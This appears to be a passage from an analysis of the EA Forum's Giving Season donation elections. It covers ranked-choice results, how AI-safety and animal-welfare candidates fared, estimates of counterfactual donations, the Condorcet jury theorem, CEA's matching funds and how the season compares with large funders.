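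Jason is right that the split matters little, but if the election is meant to show what users prefer, that is a reason to count all their preferences. Publishing the ballots solves most of the problem for anyone willing to analyse them. Most people will see only the winners, so CEA could add a table of head-to-head results to its announcement, which would take almost no work and wouldn't require a new voting system.

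A harder problem is that nobody can judge 40 candidates properly. Jason spent five to ten minutes on his first ballot in 2024. He suggested showing each voter only 8 to 12 candidates, because he thought careful opinions about each candidate from a quarter of the voters would be more useful than hasty ones from all of them.

### How the AI safety candidates did

No organisation devoted mainly to AI safety has won any of the three elections, though two have come close.

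The Long-Term Future Fund, which pays largely for work on AI and other catastrophic risks, started the 2023 count in second place with 10 per cent of the points, behind Rethink Priorities (13 per cent) and ahead of the other two eventual winners (9 per cent each). It was the last candidate to be eliminated. Its supporters were more likely than any other candidate's to give it their highest score, but only 28 per cent of voters gave it any points, compared with 33 to 41 per cent for the winners. Whenever a candidate was eliminated, its supporters' points moved to the other candidates on their ballots, and the winners were on more of those ballots. The Long-Term Future Fund gained a lot of points when the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund was eliminated, but not enough to catch up. Projects aimed at reducing large future risks had 22 per cent of the initial points between them and received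 no money.

In 2024 PauseAI US had more first choices than two of the three winners, but only 166 people ranked it at all, while each winner appeared on about 250 ballots. Some supporters believed in its approach, and some voted for it because Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund it. Sarah Cheng, who helped to run the election, put it first after finding its appeal surprisingly convincing. Other voters thought it was doing harm. Of the 44 people who ranked every candidate, 10 put PauseAI US last, whereas an even spread would have given each candidate about one last place. People who rank every candidate aren't typical voters, but this is fairly good evidence that PauseAI US divided opinion.

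The last-place rankings didn't hurt PauseAI US, because an instant-runoff count doesn't subtract votes for dislike. Leaving a candidate off the ballot is a stronger rejection, since the ballot can then never transfer to it. PauseAI US lost because too few supporters of other candidates had ranked it high enough for their votes to reach it. Even voters who cared about AI didn't all support the same groups. One voter ranked PauseAI US highly but left out every other AI organisation, because he didn't trust them to want slower progress.

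Elmore didn't enter in 2025. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she explained that her father had been dying and she had no time, and that the 2024 election had been poor value. She had spent many hours answering demanding questions and finished high in the rankings without receiving any of the fund. Separate donations from a few people who read the discussion made it worth her time financially, but she wasn't sure it was better than what she would otherwise have done.

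Without PauseAI US, the strongest candidates connected with AI were Forethought and CEEALAR. On 28 November 2025, both were in the top six and Shrimp Welfare Project was not. By the close of voting, Shrimp Welfare Project had overtaken them, probably helped by the many animal welfare candidates whose ballots could pass to it. Some voters also ranked it higher for strategic reasons. Ariel Simnegar, for example, preferred the Arthropoda Foundation but put Shrimp Welfare Project first and Animal Welfare Fund second.

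## How much money the season moves, and whether to give through it

Only the election fund has an exact total, and it is probably the smaller part of the season's money. Many people who read an appeal donate directly to the organisation, so CEA can only estimate how much they give. The counterfactual share of that money is even harder to estimate. If a charity traces $10,000 to its Forum post, but half of it came from people who were going to give anyway, the post raised $5,000 in counterfactual donations.

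### What the organisers have estimated

The organisers calculated that organisations raised between $130,000 and $150,000 by posting on the Forum during the 2024 season, five or six times that year's election fund. According to *Funding Strategy Week 2025*, this is the combined total. Divided equally among the nearly 40 election candidates, even the higher figure would come to only about $4,000 each.

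The organisers gave this range in their 2025 announcements but didn't explain how they arrived at it or say whether it includes the election fund. If it does, the appeals alone brought in roughly $104,000 to $124,000.

The words "as a result" suggest that the organisers meant to leave out gifts that would have happened anyway, but they didn't explain how they could tell. They probably relied on what people reported. When CEA launched its new page of appeals in 2025, for example, Tremlett asked readers to tell him if it led to any donations. A charity can count the donors who mention the Forum, but it has to ask them what they would otherwise have done, and they may not know.

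Animal Charity Evaluators, which researches and recommends animal charities, has estimated this difference for its own work. Its *Highlights from Our 2024 Charity Evaluations AMA* reports that it influenced $8.5 million of donations to its recommended charities in the year to March 2024, and estimates that $3.7 million of this, or 44 per cent, would not have reached them otherwise. If the Forum's range counts influenced donations and the same share applies, the season's counterfactual total for 2024 is about $57,000 to $65,000. This estimate is only a rough guide, because the two audiences differ, and it still includes money that donors moved from one good charity to another.

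A single donor could greatly change the total. After the 2025 season, Tremlett invited Forum users to list their gifts in *Where did you donate this year?* (2025). One had given just under $120,000, mostly through GiveWell. Another had given $129,000, more than a year's income, largely to political work on AI safety. If one such donor had chosen a charity because of a Forum post in 2024, that gift alone could have made up most of the organisers' estimate.

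The evidence for the other years is thinner. For 2023, the organisers built a model in Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with uncertain numbers. Tremlett presented the result as a chart of probabilities, with no total in the text, and wrote that the roughly $30,000 raised through the election was only part of the money the events had moved. The *Giving Season 2024 Announcement* credited the first Marginal Funding Week with "a lot of direct donations" but gave no figure. It also reported that people had spent 2,800 hours reading posts about effective giving that season, which shows interest but not how much anyone gave.

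The organisers hoped to beat the 2024 figure in 2025. The EA Forum's *Giving Season 2025* page, updated after the season, gives only the old estimate. The election fund fell by about 40 per cent that year, but direct donations could have risen.

### Whether the season changes minds

In 2023 CEA asked voters whether Giving Season had changed their donation priorities. The most common answer, from 184 people, was no change. Another 94 said their priorities had changed a bit, 14 said noticeably and two said totally, while 48 left the question blank. About a third reported some change, but fewer than one in 20 reported a large one.

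These figures can't be applied to Forum users in general. Voters were interested enough in the season to fill in a ballot, and someone whose priorities had just changed had an extra reason to vote. Some readers may also have changed their minds without voting. The question was about priorities, not money, so a student moving $50 counted as much as an engineer moving $50,000. People answered in the first half of December, before many had made their donations for the year.

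The voters' comments are more convincing because some voters explained what caused the change. In several of the 74 comments CEA received, voters credited a post arguing that animal welfare is a better use of money than global health. One voter had given 80 per cent of their donation budget to a deworming charity for years. Posts on the Forum persuaded them that animal welfare was more underfunded, so they gave the 80 per cent to the Animal Welfare Fund instead. Another voter kept up their usual donation to GiveWell and also gave to some new charities because of the season. Many people also praised the appeal from Rethink Priorities, which later won the election.

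Voters who reported a change gave more points than other voters to the Animal Welfare Fund, Charity Entrepreneurship's fund for new charities and Rethink Priorities. They gave fewer to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to people in poverty. This fits the comments, but the organisers warned that the sample was small and that these voters may have been unusual to begin with.

Tremlett also wrote in 2024 that a survey of the wider movement had found that the election influenced people's donations. None of the dozens of people who listed their 2025 gifts in his thread named a Marginal Funding Week appeal as the reason, but he had asked only where they gave, and most didn't explain their choices.

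The season probably changes where a few people give, and in 2023 it probably moved some money towards animal welfare. This is an improvement only if the post that persuaded those donors was right.

### Giving directly, through experts or through the election

A donor who has read the appeals can give to one of the charities, to a fund whose grantmakers choose where the money goes, or to the election fund. In 2025, donors to the election fund had to give before they knew how it would be split. Of every $100, $44 went to the Animal Welfare Fund and $28 each to Shrimp Welfare Project and AMF.

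One of the organisers' arguments for the election fund is that hundreds of voters can read different appeals and combine what they learn, while no single donor can read them all. A vote may also correct for a donor's own biases. Tremlett adds that splitting a gift between causes can be a hedge, or make it easier for people to change their minds about which cause matters most. He advises against the fund for anyone who knows of a better opportunity, such as someone with inside knowledge of a project. He also accepts that a donor who mainly wants somebody else to choose could use an ordinary fund.

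The more distinctive argument is that a larger fund attracts attention, which would lead organisations to write better appeals, voters to argue more carefully, and the charities to raise more money outside the fund. Tremlett himself gave $1,000 in November 2025, almost a tenth of what users gave that year, because he thought a larger fund would raise the stakes.

The record so far doesn't support the idea that a larger fund draws more participation very well. The fund has shrunk every year, yet more people voted in 2024 than in 2023, and more organisations stood in 2025 than in 2024. Turnout did fall in 2025, so the size of the fund may have some effect, but other things clearly matter more. A charity has good reason to post even if the fund is tiny, because readers can donate to it directly. Another $100 in the fund seems very unlikely to lead anyone to write a better appeal.

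### The jury theorem

One person who gave to the 2025 fund expected the vote to choose charities about as cost-effective as their own picks. They saw at least one reason it might do better, which they gave as "something something Condorcet Jury Theorem". This theorem, from the eighteenth-century French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet, applies when a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and voters make mistakes independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. As the group grows, its chance of being right approaches 100 per cent.

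If three voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 per cent. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2 per cent, because any of the three could be wrong. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 101 voters, the figure is about 98 per cent.

However, Forum voters often read the same posts and watch the same leaderboard. If three voters all believe the same post, and the post is right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is also right 60 per cent of the time, no better than one voter. If instead they all follow the post in half of cases and think independently in the other half, their majority is right 62.4 per cent of the time. Adding more voters can never raise that above 80 per cent, because in a fifth of cases they all follow a wrong post.

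The election also has dozens of candidates rather than two. With 40 candidates, a random choice has a 2.5 per cent chance of being the best. Each voter might have a 10 per cent chance of picking the best charity, four times the random rate, but a 15 per cent chance of picking a famous charity that is merely good. If the charity with the most first choices wins, adding voters then makes the wrong result more certain. Transferring votes between candidates can help, but only if voters recognise the best charity somewhere in their rankings.

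One voter described this problem in a 2024 comment under Tremlett's discussion thread, regretting that people seemed to be choosing organisations they had heard of or ones that matched their "team". In 2023 the organisers had encouraged people to vote even if they hadn't read all the posts and didn't feel informed, and said it would take two to ten minutes (*Vote in the Donation Election by 15 December* (2023)). That is a good way to get more people involved, but it is poorly suited to producing the independent, better-than-chance judgements that the theorem needs.

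Many voters also disagree about values, which is a deeper difficulty. Someone who thinks shrimps matter a great deal and someone who thinks they hardly matter can agree on every fact about a stunner and still vote differently. Counting their votes shows which view is more common on the Forum, but it shows which is correct only if people are more likely than not to be right about the moral question too.

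Even where the theorem applies, the vote has to do better than a grantmaker would. A grantmaker who is right 70 per cent of the time does better than a majority vote of three or five independent voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, but slightly worse than a vote of seven. The election has far more than seven voters, but probably far fewer than 314 independent opinions about most of the candidates.

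### How much to trust to a vote or a fund

Jesper, a Forum user who has given to the election fund, sees donation elections as a fun way to start discussions but would let one decide at most 1 per cent of his giving. He was replying in Tremlett's thread to a student who had donated to AMF because it beat The Humane League, an animal charity, in a university club's election. The student argued that the gift was small compared with later ones, and that both causes would get money over a lifetime. Jesper thinks expert-run funds are much better for people who don't want to choose charities themselves, and he gave such funds about 90 per cent of his own donations in 2025.

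His advice seems right for most donors. A small gift to the election is a reasonable way to support an event they enjoy, but they should decide where the rest goes in some other way.

Giving through expert-run funds also requires trust. In a comment on *Donation Election 2025 Winners*, Vasco Grilo complained that the Animal Welfare Fund publishes too little about its grants. Its latest payout report described three of them in more detail, with only a few paragraphs on each. Partly to encourage the fund to be more open, Grilo preferred to give to Animal Charity Evaluators, which publishes full reviews of the charities it recommends. He accepted that the fund couldn't write a detailed review of every grant, but suggested it publish some applications and a few longer assessments with cost-effectiveness estimates.

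The EA Animal Welfare Fund publishes a fair amount about its grants. Its review of 2024 breaks them down by species and continent. EA Funds' *Animal Welfare Fund* page describes individual grants, such as $130,000 to the Animal Welfare League for work against cages in Ghana and three other African countries. Donors can see where the money went and some of the results, but they can't easily check why the fund chose these grants over the ones it rejected, even though they rely on it to choose well.

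Giving through the election doesn't avoid this problem, because the Animal Welfare Fund has won every year and received about a third of the money distributed. Anyone who shares Grilo's concern would do better to give directly to a charity they can assess or to a more transparent fund.

### What the match adds

CEA's match makes the election fund look like a better deal than it is. In 2025 users gave about twice the $5,000 CEA had promised to match, so CEA would have paid the full amount even if any one smaller donor had given nothing. Someone who gave $20 therefore added $20 to the fund, not $40. Giving early didn't change this, because an early donation only used up matching money that a later one would have used.

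In a footnote to *Donation Election Fund*, the organisers ask donors to see the match mainly as a sign that CEA takes the fund seriously, and also describe it as a possible way to move CEA's money to projects that users choose. In 2023 the money came from a budget for prizes and similar projects, and would probably have gone into CEA's general funds if nobody had used it. The match as a whole gives charities $5,000 they wouldn't otherwise get, at CEA's expense, but an individual donor can take very little credit for it.

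The second match in 2024 was different because CEA announced it five days before the vote closed, when donations were coming in slowly. Tremlett called it "genuinely counter-factual" because he thought donors had only a 20 per cent chance of using it up. If he was right, an extra dollar had about an 80 per cent chance of bringing another dollar from CEA, and a gift of $100 added about $180 to the fund on average. Tremlett didn't say in the results whether donors had used up the match. A match gives donors little reason to contribute if CEA expects to pay it in full anyway.

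### Next to the large funders

The season moves very little money compared with what large funders now give. Reid announced in November 2026 that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures had committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 to 2028, or about $4.1 million a day. At that rate, the organisers' highest estimate of what their appeals raised in 2024 equals less than an hour of giving, and the 2025 election fund equals about five minutes.

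This affects which donations add most, but a small donation still has value, because a bednet protects the same family whoever pays for it. Reid acknowledges that more funding lowers the marginal cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's grants, since the best opportunities get money first, though he expects plenty of very good ones to remain. He also expects more donors in the coming years, which would make each additional life more expensive to save. A donor who wants to fund global health therefore has a reason to give now.

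Small donors may make more difference in areas that the largest funders avoid. Good Ventures has stopped funding work on shrimps, farmed insects and wild animals, and the Animal Welfare Fund describes itself as the main large funder left for shrimps and wild animals. The fund granted $3.7 million in 2024, so it is small enough for ordinary donors to matter, but the $6,694 it received from the 2025 election was only about 0.1 per cent of what it planned to grant that year.

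In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis argues that the movement increasingly funds a small, privileged subculture based around the technology industry. Nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in grants in 2025 went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, compared with about $150 million for global health. Davis thinks much of the AI money supports conferences, think tanks and fellowships for people already in the movement.

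Davis bases this case on Coefficient Giving's grants rather than on Giving Season, and the 2025 figures are already somewhat out of date. By the end of November 2026, Coefficient Giving had paid out about $373 million that year on GiveWell's recommendations alone, though its spending on AI may have grown too. The complaint applies to some of the appeals in Marginal Funding Week, which ask for money to house, train or employ people in the movement, but it applies less well to the election. Rethink Priorities, which does much of its research for the movement, has received about 30 per cent of the election's money over three years, but in 2025 all of the money went to animal welfare and bednets. Davis himself uses AMF as an example of a charity that is hard to object to.
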